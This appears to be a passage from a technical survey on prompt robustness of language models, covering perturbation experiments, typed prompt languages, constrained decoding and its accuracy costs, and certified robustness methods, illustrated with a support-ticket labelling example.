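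How much the output has to change depends on the overlap between the old and new types. When "at most 600 words" becomes "at most 610 words", every old answer is still acceptable. "At least 400 words" and "at most 400 words" share only the texts of exactly 400 words. The labels "high" and "low" share nothing, so a model that reliably meets both specifications cannot have output invariance. Suppose T(c) and T(c′) share no outputs and the model meets each specification at least 95 per cent of the time. The probability of an output in T(c) is then at least 0.95 under c and at most 0.05 under c′, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.90.

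Scoring such a test requires knowing T(c′). This is easy for the reconfigured prompts in IFEval++, where a program can check the new word limit. For the support tickets, someone has to relabel every edited ticket.

### Deleted words and flipped words

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six models on 50 exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise on problems with automatic tests. They edited each description in up to ten cumulative steps, in one of three ways:

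- **Deletion**: remove 10 per cent of the remaining tokens at each step.
- **Flip**: swap one pivotal word, such as "max" for "min".
- **Jargon**: replace an ordinary word with an obscure technical term.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the new words for the flips and the jargon, with instructions to create an exercise that would not pass the same tests. Each edited prompt came in two forms, one with the original function name and one with the neutral name "solved". The models wrote 11,853 programs, which Ismailov and Asanova ran against the original tests:

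| Edit | Passed the original tests, function name kept | Passed the original tests, function name replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flip | 46% | 34% |

The 85 per cent is the rate they report after deleting 90 per cent of the prompt. It is close to the rate for unedited prompts, where the models failed about 8 to 15 per cent of the exercises. The prompts may have lost 65 per cent of their text rather than 90, because removing 10 per cent of what remains ten times leaves 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent. The experiment used only three of the six models.

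Ismailov and Asanova regard the high pass rate as a fault, because a model with so little information should ask for clarification. But deleting text usually removes requirements, which makes the type larger. A program that solves the full exercise therefore still satisfies the remaining description, unless the deletion removed a word such as "not". The prompt also demanded Python code, which Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge discouraged questions and refusals.

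The 85 per cent result shows that the models could work out the task without the full description. LeetCode exercises and their solutions are widely available online, so the models may have reproduced solutions from their training data. They may also have inferred the task from function names such as `reverse_string`, as a programmer who had never seen the exercise could. The 20-point drop once the name was gone fits both explanations. Testing the models on exercises published after their training, with equally descriptive names, would help to separate the two.

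The 54 per cent of programs that "react" to a flip are those that failed the original tests, and they did not necessarily solve the new exercise. Some were probably just faulty, as some were without any edit. A program that passed may also have been correct for the new exercise. For instance, changing "non-negative" to "positive" does not affect the results if none of the tests contains a zero. The true rate of adaptation could therefore be higher or lower than 54 per cent. The flips also accumulated, and by the tenth step fewer than 30 per cent of most models' programs passed, so a single flip probably caused fewer failures than the overall figure suggests.

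When a word in the prompt is replaced with jargon, the right answer is sometimes unclear. One exercise asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When "phonemes" replaced "characters", all six models still wrote the usual program that splits the text at spaces. A phoneme is a unit of sound, so the edited definition makes little sense for written text, and a careful programmer might assume it was a mistake and write the same program.

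Models that reason before answering did not do clearly better. After the jargon edits, they passed the original tests 4 percentage points more often than their ordinary counterparts, and after the flips the difference was not statistically significant. The reasoning models' explanations often changed more than their programs. More than half of the explanations whose wording changed most came with a program that still passed the original tests.

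### Predicting what a program returns

For some tasks, a computer can work out the correct answer to every edited prompt. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) uses CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model predicts what a short Python function returns for a given input. For example, if a function adds "a" to the end of its input, the correct answer for "x9j" is "x9ja". Changing the input to "x9k" changes the correct answer to "x9ka".

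They generated ten new inputs for each of 684 functions, using a method that accounts for data types such as text or lists, and ran the functions to obtain the new answers. This tests whether the model's answer changes when it should. In a separate experiment, they tested whether it stays the same when it should by keeping the input and rewriting the function without changing what it does. They swapped operands, exchanged the branches of conditions, converted loops or inserted code with no effect. They also replaced variable names with common but irrelevant ones.

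| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | All ten new inputs correct | Rewritten function | New variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% | 57.9% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on new inputs, while the other three models' accuracy fell by at most about 2. Its errors were concentrated in certain functions. All ten predictions were correct for 56 per cent of the functions, but if each prediction had been correct with probability 0.796 independently of the others, this would have been only 0.796¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent.

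Repeating old answers cannot fully explain GPT-5.2's losses. Its accuracy fell by about 23 points even when the functions changed but the answers did not, so repeating the old answer would have been correct. The model may also have seen the benchmark in training and done unusually well on the exact original questions.

The drop became harder to interpret when Spiess and colleagues added instructions to analyse data types and consider possible errors. GPT-5.2's accuracy then fell to 76.2 per cent on the original inputs and 76.0 per cent on the new ones, so the large gap between them disappeared. In about 4 per cent of the cases it had previously answered correctly, the model now predicted an error that did not occur, but the cause of the other new mistakes is unclear. All three commercial models ran with default settings, which may differ in how much reasoning they allow. The gap may therefore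 reflect one combination of prompt and settings as much as the model's ability to follow changes.

Some new inputs made the functions crash, so the correct answer was an error message instead of a value. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 identified the right error in only 14.8 per cent of these cases, and Gemini 3 Pro in 48.6 per cent. Adding an instruction and an example about errors raised these figures to 80.6 and 98.2 per cent. The original prompt required a literal value and did not mention errors, so many of the wrong answers may have come from following the instructions too closely. If a changed input requires a different kind of output, the prompt needs to allow for it.

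### Excessive invariance

Research on image classifiers offers an explanation for why a model might ignore changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a change to a picture a nuisance if a person would still give the picture the same label, and semantic if the label should change. A classifier can be too invariant to semantic changes as well as too sensitive to nuisance ones.

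The researchers demonstrated excessive invariance with a network that can run backwards, from its final numbers to a picture. The network uses only some of these numbers, the class scores, to choose a label. The researchers combined the class scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had the same class scores as the first. They could replace the visible content of almost any picture this way without changing any of the 1,000 class probabilities. Searching for pictures like these also worked, approximately, on a standard network that cannot run backwards.

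Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. If a few features predict the label well, this objective does little to make the network use any others. The function names in the LeetCode exercises may have a similar effect. If the name almost always identifies the exercise, a model can get most answers right without giving enough weight to "max" or "min" in the description.

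Training a classifier to resist small changes can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained this way were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes of label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the general argument, which also applies to the ticket prompt. Changing "now" to "not" alters the correct label and rewording the request for JSON does not, but the rewording takes more edits. A model trained to ignore every change within a radius that covers the rewording must therefore also ignore the "not", while a radius small enough to exclude the "not" gives no protection against the rewording.

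A better distance would put every input closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because a classifier with that distance and one correctly labelled example of each class could give any new input the label of the nearest example.

They tested the argument on handwritten digits. For 87 per cent of the test pictures, their network was proven to keep the original, correct label if each pixel's brightness changed by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then made changes within this limit that were meant to turn one digit into another, and asked 40 people to label the results. The network's labels matched people's labels about 60 per cent of the time on 100 pictures altered by a program, and only 12 per cent of the time on 50 pictures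 altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it covered some changes that should have changed the label.

In principle, the conflict disappears if the neighbourhood contains only specification-preserving changes, or if the requirement uses T(c′). In practice, shrinking the neighbourhood was not enough, because even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 missed more changes of digit than an ordinary network. Training on shifted and rotated pictures helped, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary one. These experiments used small image classifiers, so they show a risk for language models but don't measure how large it is.

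### Types that change during a conversation

The definition of T(c′) treats each context separately and does not describe how one type turns into the next. Poernomo (2025), in *DHoTT*, proposes a formal language for this, called Dynamic Homotopy Type Theory. It extends homotopy type theory, which treats types as spaces, their elements as points and equalities as paths between points. In the extended theory, every judgment also has a time, and a type A may differ between an earlier time τ and a later time τ′. A "drift" p is a way of carrying elements from the earlier version to the later one:

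If a : A at time τ, and p is a drift from τ to τ′, then transport(p, a) : A at time τ′.

If the company renames the label "medium" to "normal" halfway through a conversation, each old label has one new counterpart, so the change is reversible. But if it merges "low" and "medium" into "routine", nobody can recover the old label from the new one. Poernomo treats an irreversible change as a rupture and adds a "healing" term, which explicitly links an old element to its new counterpart. Anything that depends on the type carries over automatically after ordinary drift, but after a rupture someone has to supply a version for each side and show that the two agree. For example, a rule that sends "medium" tickets to a particular team would need a new version for "routine".

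The paper gives proofs that the rules have a consistent mathematical interpretation, that they add no new theorems to ordinary homotopy type theory, and that equivalent types can still count as equal at each time. It leaves open whether every term involving a rupture can be computed to a standard form. Some of the proofs appear to have gaps. The treatment of ruptures relies on a lemma that drift never merges two elements, but the definition of drift allows such merging, for example of "low" and "medium". The proof that there are no new theorems assumes that whatever holds in the standard model of homotopy type theory is provable, but that model satisfies the law of excluded middle, which homotopy type theory does not prove.

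The theory also assumes that a drift can carry every element forward. *Open Horn Type Theory* (Poernomo, 2025) drops this assumption and adds a second kind of judgment, Γ ⊢⁻ J, to record positive evidence that J fails to hold together. If the company abolished "medium" without a replacement, such a judgment could record that the old label has no counterpart in the new type.

Poernomo illustrates the dynamic theory with invented conversations, such as one that moves from domestic cats to Schrödinger's cat, but reports no experiment on a language model. Poernomo proposes checking for ruptures during a conversation, using embedding similarity as a rough substitute for a proof that two meanings are connected. This similarity check could easily miss small edits that reverse the meaning, such as changing "now" to "not".

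## Typed prompt languages and constrained decoding

Nobody can test a model on every prompt, but the software around the model can guarantee some properties of the output for all of them. It can check each reply and reject invalid ones, or it can stop the model from producing them. Both methods need a type that a program can recognize, so for the support tickets they are more promising for T1 (valid JSON) and T2 (a JSON object with an allowed label) than for T3, which also requires the correct label.

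### A language in which every reply is a string

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small typed language for agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and use its replies to choose the next step. The language extends the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language in which programs are functions, with constructs for calling a model, calling other programs (tools), repeating a step up to a fixed number of times, storing data and checking results.

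A call to a model with settings θ and prompt p has this type:

Γ ⊢ lam p θ : Str → Str, for every string p

Str is the type of all strings, so the call is a function that takes a string, such as a ticket, and returns a string. The call has this type for every prompt. In this sense, λ_A has type preservation under perturbation for the largest possible neighbourhood, but only because Str includes every possible output, whether it is `{"urgency": "high"}`, an apology or an empty reply.

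Liu proves versions of the classical preservation and progress theorems for this language. The case for model calls takes one line of the preservation proof, because the model returns a string and the call's type is string. Progress holds except when a runtime check called a guard fails, which leaves the program stuck. An evaluation that ends therefore gives either a value of the declared type or a guard failure. The proof assistant Coq checked the core theorems, but they assume that every model and tool call returns a result. Liu notes that timeouts and rate limits in real services may break this assumption. The theorems also cover only greedy decoding (temperature 0).

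A guard gives the company a finer type than Str. The term `guard e P` runs e and then tests the result with a program P. If P checks whether a string belongs to T2, any string that passes has the type {x : Str | P(x)}, the set of strings for which P holds. The queueing program then never receives a reply outside T2.

The theorem doesn't limit how often the guard fails, though. The four ticket prompts from earlier had success rates from 0.40 to 0.95. With a guard, the program is type-safe under all four wordings, and would be even if the model never produced an acceptable reply. The guard keeps bad replies out of the queue, but how many tickets get a label still depends on the wording.

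The language provides one guarantee that is less trivial and holds for every prompt. A loop with a limit of n steps stops after at most n rounds, whatever the model's replies contain, provided that each call ends. If the loop reaches the limit, it returns its current state, which has the right type even if the task is unfinished.

Liu also uses the language to check agents' configuration files before they run. Of 835 files from GitHub, 94.1 per cent lacked something that the language requires, such as a model, a prompt or a way to stop. Many of these omissions were not real faults, because the missing part was in separate program code. Liu found that 27 of a sample of 50 reported errors were genuine. Such a check can find a missing part, but it cannot be used to predict whether a reply will be in T2.

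### Casting a reply to a type

Wu, Yang and Murali (2026), in *Imprompt*, present a prompt language with finer types. A type there consists of a description in words, which goes into the prompt, and a constraint on strings that a program can test. The type Bool contains only "true" and "false", and Dyn, the type of unchecked replies, contains every string. The company could define a type Urgency that contains "low", "medium" and "high", and then write:

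```
let u = reason "How urgent is this ticket? {ticket}" as Urgency
```

The keyword `reason` sends an instruction to the model, and `as` casts the reply to a type. Their typing rules are:

- If Γ ⊢ e : S, then Γ ⊢ reason e : Dyn.
- If Γ ⊢ e : S, then Γ ⊢ e as T : T, for any type T.

These rules catch some mistakes before the program calls a model. For example, the condition of an `if` statement must have type Bool, so the type checker rejects a program that branches on a reply without casting it.

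The rule for casts is very permissive because S and T need not be related. Wu and colleagues give the example of asking what day of the week it is and casting the answer to Bool. The type checker accepts this, and the model has to answer "true" or "false".

In many programming languages, casting an unsuitable value raises an error. A cast in Imprompt instead makes the model generate a value of the new type, while the software blocks every other output. The cast can still fail if the call exceeds its time limit, which Wu and colleagues set at 120 seconds in their experiments. But if the question and the type don't match, the model usually returns a well-typed but meaningless answer, whereas a guard in λ_A would have reported a problem if the original reply had been "Tuesday".

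Wu and colleagues prove that any string a compiled program produces satisfies a constraint derived from the program's types and control flow. This constraint may be looser than the program. Suppose the company's program asks the model whether a whole office is affected, then outputs "high" if so and "low" otherwise. One of Imprompt's two compilers turns the entire program into a single prompt, and its constraint allows the outputs of both branches. The model can then reply "low" even if it would have answered "yes" to the question about the office.

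The other compiler runs the program step by step. It sends the question to the model in a separate call, and ordinary code then picks the branch. The output is now "high" whenever the model answers "true", but that answer may be wrong.

### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

Imprompt enforces its casts with constrained decoding, which rules out tokens that would break a format while the model is generating. To keep the ticket example short, suppose that only these three outputs are acceptable:

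- `{"urgency": "low"}`
- `{"urgency": "medium"}`
- `{"urgency": "high"}`

Let s be the partial output so far. The allowed set A(s) contains every token that can follow s and still lead to one of the three outputs. It contains the stop token only if s is already complete. Decoding then repeats five steps:

1. Run the model on the context c and the partial output s to get a probability p(t | c, s) for every token t.
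2. Work out the allowed set A(s).
3. Set the probability of every other token to 0 (masking).
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum Z, so that they add up to 1 again (renormalizing).
5. Sample a token from the new probabilities and append it to s, or finish if it is the stop token.

In symbols, the new probability of an allowed token is:

q(t | c, s) = p(t | c, s) / Z, where Z = Σ p(t′ | c, s) over all t′ in A(s)

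At the start, s is empty. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and an opening brace 0.30, the mask removes "Sure" and the output begins with the brace. The next few tokens have only one possible spelling, so the model has no real choice until s is `{"urgency": "`. Suppose the probabilities at that point are as follows, with each label as a single token:

| Next token | Probability from the model | In A(s)? | Probability after steps 3 and 4 |
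|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.45 | yes | 0.82 |
| critical | 0.35 | no | 0 |
| medium | 0.06 | yes | 0.11 |
| low | 0.04 | yes | 0.07 |
| all others | 0.10 | no | 0 |

Here Z is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.55, so the probability of "high" rises to 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82. Only the closing quotation mark, the brace and the stop token can follow the label.

An ordinary JSON parser cannot carry out step 2. It rejects `{"urgency": "hi` as incomplete, although adding `gh"}` would make it valid. The decoder must test whether a partial output can still be completed.

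Every finished output is now in T2, whatever the context contains. If generation always finishes, p(T2 | c) is 1 for every context c, so worst-case robustness is 1 for any neighbourhood. The wording that had a success rate of 0.40 then produces outputs in T2 as reliably as the original. A ticket that ends with "please answer in French" still gets an English label.

Constrained decoding guarantees valid output only if the model finishes, and a length limit can cut the output off in the middle. JSON also allows any number of spaces between symbols, so a decoder that permits all of them could let a model produce blanks until it reaches the limit. Allowing only one layout, as in this example, prevents the run of blanks. The company also needs access to the decoding software, or a provider that offers constrained decoding.

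The choice among the three labels still depends on the prompt, because the mask only rescales the model's probabilities. The mask can also change the balance between labels. Suppose the first token of the label is "high" with probability 0.6 and "medium" with probability 0.4. After "high", the model adds "est" nine times out of ten, which gives the forbidden label "highest". After "medium", it always closes the quotation mark. Without the mask, the model replies "high" with probability 0.06 and "medium" with probability 0.40, so 13 per cent of valid replies are "high". With the mask, the model cannot add "est", so 60 per cent of replies are "high".

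This happens because step 2 checks only whether a valid continuation exists, not how probable it is. Constrained decoding is therefore not equivalent to discarding invalid replies and sampling again. Either method may give better labels, depending on the tickets.

### Types for program code

The same method works for much richer types if a program can still carry out step 2. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) applied it to TypeScript, a programming language whose compiler checks types. When they tested models without constraints, an average of 94 per cent of compilation errors came from failed type checks and only 6 per cent from broken syntax, so a decoder that enforces syntax alone would prevent few of the errors.

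Types are harder to enforce than syntax because they depend on what the program has already declared. In one example, a function converts text to a number called `num`, and the partial program ends with `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` takes a string, so `num` has the wrong type. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is correct syntax but does not compile. With type-constrained decoding, it continued with `.toString()`, which converts the number to a string.

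Mündler and colleagues carry out step 2 with an automaton, a machine that reads the program one character at a time and moves between states. Each state records which part of the program the automaton is reading, which variables exist and what type the current expression must have. The automaton can be in several states at once, because a partial program can sometimes be parsed in more than one way. From every state it can reach, the program can be completed so that it is well-typed. A token is therefore allowed if at least one state remains after the automaton has read it.

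Building such an automaton requires knowing whether an expression of one type can be extended into an expression of another. Types are treated as points in a graph and operations as arrows between them. From `number`, the member `toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`. A search along the arrows finds this route, so `num`, a variable of type `number`, can begin an argument that must be a string.

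Some operations produce ever more complicated types, so the search could go on forever. Mündler and colleagues prevent this by not exploring types that are much more complicated than the current ones. The automaton may then forbid some well-typed programs, but it never allows a partial program that has no well-typed completion. The guarantee still holds because it only requires that every program the automaton accepts be well-typed.

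They tested six open models with between 2 and 34 billion parameters. One task was to write functions for the 159 HumanEval problems, with four attempts at each, which gives 636 programs per model. The table shows how many failed to compile for four of the models:

| Model | No constraint | Syntax constraint (estimate) | Type constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 92 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 13 | 2 |
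| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 71 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 17 | 2 |

The estimate for the syntax constraint is generous because it assumes that every program with a syntax error would have compiled under the constraint. Across all six models, the type constraint removed about 75 per cent of compilation errors on HumanEval and 52 per cent on MBPP, another set of programming problems.

Some errors remained, at least partly because the guarantee covers only finished programs, and Mündler and colleagues counted the partial program if a run took more than 300 seconds. Their proofs are for a small core language. The implementation extends that language to part of TypeScript, and they used tests to compare its behaviour with the official compiler's.

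The figures in the last column come from a system that first generates each program without the constraint, then regenerates it with the constraint only if it fails to compile. Mündler and colleagues used this procedure because their implementation does not support some features of TypeScript.

A program that compiles can still give wrong results. When models wrote new functions or translated them from Python, constrained decoding raised the share of programs that passed their functional tests by only 3.5 to 5.5 per cent in relative terms. Stronger models had little to gain because most of their programs already compiled. Only 17 of Qwen2.5 32B's 636 programs failed to compile, so fixing all of them could raise its success rate by at most 2.7 percentage points. The relative gain was larger, at 37 per cent on average, when models were asked to repair programs that did not compile.

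### Valid replies with wrong answers

A constraint can also make the answers themselves worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured this in small language models, mostly with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which can run on a phone or laptop. The tasks had answers that a program could check, such as short arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and keeping track of who holds an object. One experiment used four models and 100 problems, so each row of the table covers 400 replies:

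| How the model had to answer | Correct answer | Valid format | Correct and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for JSON | 31.5% | 70.0% | 24.5% |
| A schema enforces JSON with only the answer | 26.8% | 99.0% | 26.8% |
| A schema enforces JSON with reasoning and the answer | 36.5% | 97.8% | 36.5% |
| The model reasons freely, then a constraint applies | 40.7% | 100.0% | 40.7% |

For the tickets, "valid format" corresponds to T2 and "correct and valid" to T3. Enforcing the answer-only schema raised the share of valid replies by 29 percentage points, but the share that were both correct and valid by only 2.3 points. The schema kept broken JSON from invalidating some correct answers, but the models also answered correctly less often.

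Delaying the constraint worked better. The model first writes out its reasoning without restrictions, then uses that text as context for a short, constrained answer, so the answer's format is still guaranteed. However, the prompt-only condition did not ask for reasoning, so the timing of the constraint does not alone explain the rise from 24.5 to 40.7 per cent. The models did almost as well when they wrote their reasoning inside the JSON object, which suggests that writing out the reasoning accounts for much of the gain.

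Ray considers this experiment small and also reports a larger one, with three models and 15,000 replies across five ways of answering. In the larger experiment, the answer-only schema raised validity from 61.5 to 100 per cent but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent. Replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent of the total. The company's queueing program would therefore stop reporting errors while more tickets went to the wrong queue.

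Ray defines the "constraint tax" as the accuracy a model loses under the constraint, and counts any gain as a tax of zero. Two of the three models lost accuracy. The third, SmolLM2, produced so little valid JSON on its own that the schema improved its results.

The largest loss comes from a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned requests for calendar appointments into JSON objects with a date, a time, a duration and other fields. All 200 replies were valid with or without an enforced schema, but the share with the right content fell from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent under the schema. All 104 wrong replies under the schema had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes instead of the requested 30, and only two had another error. Because the errors were almost all in one field, they may reflect a peculiarity of this model, schema and decoding software, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to other tasks.

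Even a hard schema did not always give perfect validity. Validity was 99.0 per cent in the small experiment and 98.9 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters. Ray does not explain the remaining failures, but unfinished outputs could account for them.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, separates the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Three larger models answered 200 school maths problems, with five runs each:

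| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request alone had little effect or improved performance, while enforcement lowered performance by between 1.2 and 25.3 percentage points. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have about the same number of parameters, so size does not explain the difference between them. A company has to measure the loss for its own model and schema. Speed was a smaller concern, since enforcement slowed generation by a factor of at most 1.27 in a separate test.

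Verma also tested tool calls, in which a model names a function and supplies its arguments as JSON. A program compared each call with the expected function and arguments, without running it. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5 to 100 per cent, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0 to 57.5 per cent. Assuming the calls that were correct without the schema stayed correct, only about a third of the newly valid calls were correct. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and the schema did not change their accuracy.

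In some of Verma's tests, none of the available functions suited the request, so the right response was to make no call. Mistral-7B made no call in only 46 per cent of these cases, compared with 91.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B. A company that enforces a type should check that it includes an acceptable output for such cases. T2 has no such output, so a ticket that contains only an advertisement would still have to be labelled low, medium or high. A fourth label, such as "none", would give the model a valid output for that ticket.

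None of these experiments included a frontier model, and Ray notes that larger models may not incur the same penalty. A more capable model would give more correct labels, but constrained decoding still could not guarantee them. The company can make T1 and T2 independent of the prompt because a program can tell which partial outputs can still become an acceptable reply. For T3, the only acceptable label is the correct one for that ticket, and a program that could identify it could label the tickets without the model.

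A decoder can enforce some requirements that change from ticket to ticket, so that variation alone does not explain why it cannot enforce T3. Suppose the company also asks for a quotation from the ticket that supports the label. The decoder can allow only text that appears in the ticket, but it cannot ensure that the quotation supports the label.

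## Certified bounds on meeting a specification

Constrained decoding cannot ensure that a support ticket gets the correct label (T3). For T3, the company could look for a certificate, which is a proved or statistically guaranteed bound on how often the output meets a specification. Certificates differ in what they cover:

| Guarantee | Example for the ticket prompt | Quantity it bounds |
|---|---|---|
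| Neighbourhood | The label is correct however someone replaces the ticket's words with synonyms from a fixed list | Worst-case robustness |
| Distribution | With 95 per cent confidence, at least 93 per cent of replies have the correct label when a program draws prompts at random from a stated distribution | Average-case robustness |
| Single prompt | Under this exact prompt, the model gives the correct label with a probability between 0.80 and 0.85 | p(c) for one context c |

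### Guarantees for a whole neighbourhood

Testing every prompt in a neighbourhood is rarely possible. If ten words in a ticket have five synonyms each, there are 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million versions of the ticket. For small text classifiers, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) avoids this problem with interval bound propagation, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers:

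1. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, find the smallest and largest value that any allowed synonym would give.
2. Use these ranges to compute a range for every number in the next layer, and continue layer by layer to the output.
3. If the final ranges show that the correct class always has the highest score, no combination of synonyms can change the label.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the method to classifiers for film reviews and news, allowing up to a fixed number of typos or synonyms, such as up to three typos in the sentence "you've seen them a million times". The method's ranges cover all the allowed typos, including damaging ones that a search might miss.

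The ranges are often much wider than necessary, because the method treats related numbers as if they could vary independently. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. The sum is 2a, so it must lie between −2 and 2, but adding the ranges gives −4 to 4. Every further pair of layers like this doubles the overestimate, so after 12 layers the range is 64 times as wide as necessary.

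Training a network to keep its ranges narrow reduces the problem but has worked mainly for shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, because the ranges grew exponentially with depth.

Randomized smoothing avoids the network's internals altogether, so it works with any classifier. *CluCERT* (2025) gives a clear definition for text. Let f be a classifier, w a text and R(w) a randomly altered copy of w, for example with some words masked or replaced. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to such copies:

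g(w) = the label y with the highest probability P[f(R(w)) = y]

The guarantee holds because two similar texts produce many of the same copies once words are hidden. Suppose R hides each word with probability 0.8. A change to one word of a ticket is then visible in only 20 per cent of the copies, so no label's share of the votes can move by more than 20 percentage points. If "high" gets 75 per cent of the votes for the original ticket, it gets at least 55 per cent after any one-word change and still wins. If two words change, at least one change is visible in 36 per cent of the copies, and the guaranteed share falls to 39 per cent, which is too low to guarantee that "high" wins.

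The company would have to use g instead of f, which means running the model on many copies of every ticket. The noise also makes the labels less accurate. In the 2022 study, a smoothing method called SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96 to 82 per cent. The guarantee also covers changes that alter a ticket's meaning. If g is certified against every one-word change, it gives the same label when "now" becomes "not", which is the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues warn about.

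Neither method has produced a useful neighbourhood guarantee for free text from a large model. Smoothing relies on a vote among a few labels, but two long replies are seldom identical. *CluCERT* is about large language models but treats the model as a classifier, so its definition could apply to the ticket's label but not to a letter to the customer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that generate text about images. It leaves text prompts for future work because text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise, the random variation that researchers add to pixels. Work on smoothing continues, for example in *AdaptDel* (2025), which uses random deletion, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026).

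Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that a large model will inevitably fail on some inputs in an immense input space. If so, a guarantee for every input would be false, and no method could prove it. They therefore certify how often a model succeeds instead.

### Guarantees for a random prompt

Lumos is a programming language for defining distributions of prompts and testing a model on samples from them. For the support tickets, a Lumos program could work like this:

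1. State the confidence level, the number of samples n and the statistical method.
2. Draw a ticket with a known label, a greeting and a wording of the request at random.
3. Put them into a template and send the resulting prompt to the model.
4. Compare the reply with the known label and record a pass or a failure.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are n results, then compute an interval for the pass rate.

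Lumos stores the pieces of a prompt in a graph that links the pieces that belong together. In one of the programs by Chaudhary and colleagues, the pieces are questions, with related questions linked, so a random path through the graph gives a coherent conversation. Another program draws medical questions from a graph of drugs and diseases with more than 100,000 nodes. The size of the graph hardly affects the computing time, because calls to the model took up 99 per cent of it.

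The statistics are valid only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Each run must therefore start afresh, and the program that judges the replies must not store earlier results or change its behaviour partway through. If the provider updates the model during the test, the samples no longer come from a single model.

The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, turns the number of passes into an interval. Suppose k of n samples pass. For a two-sided interval with confidence 1 − α:

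- The lower bound is the pass rate at which k or more passes would have a probability of exactly α/2.
- The upper bound is the pass rate at which k or fewer passes would have a probability of exactly α/2.

If all n samples pass, the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is (α/2)^(1/n). For example, if 50 of 50 replies pass, the lower bound at 95 per cent confidence is 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93, so the model could still fail on 7 per cent of prompts.

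To show a pass rate of at least 99 per cent, the company needs only a lower bound, so it can use the whole 5 per cent error allowance for that bound. A model with a pass rate of exactly 99 per cent would pass 299 times in a row with probability 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, just under 5 per cent. For 298 passes the probability is slightly over 5 per cent, so the company needs 299 samples, all passing. To allow for one failure, it needs 473 samples. It has to choose the number of samples in advance, because continuing after a failure until the result looks good would invalidate the stated confidence.

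Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two vision-language models on simulated driving scenes. The "right turn" program showed each model a scene in which a right turn was possible and asked whether it was. The "braking" program put a barrier in front of the car in some scenes and asked whether the car had to stop. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for the rate of correct answers:

| Scenario | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
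|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Llava-1.5-7B | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Braking | Llava-1.5-7B | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |

The intervals for clear weather and rain do not overlap in any row, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives a sample size of 200 for each interval, but it also reports an accuracy of 83.2 per cent, which is impossible with 200 samples. That figure would fit 208 correct answers out of 250. The discrepancy in sample size is too small to affect the conclusion.

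The intervals are harder to interpret as a measure of safety. The correct answer to the right-turn question was always "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have got a perfect score. In one published failure, Qwen2-VL advised against the turn, citing poor visibility. Rain may have made the model too cautious rather than unable to see the road, and both models did better at braking in the rain.

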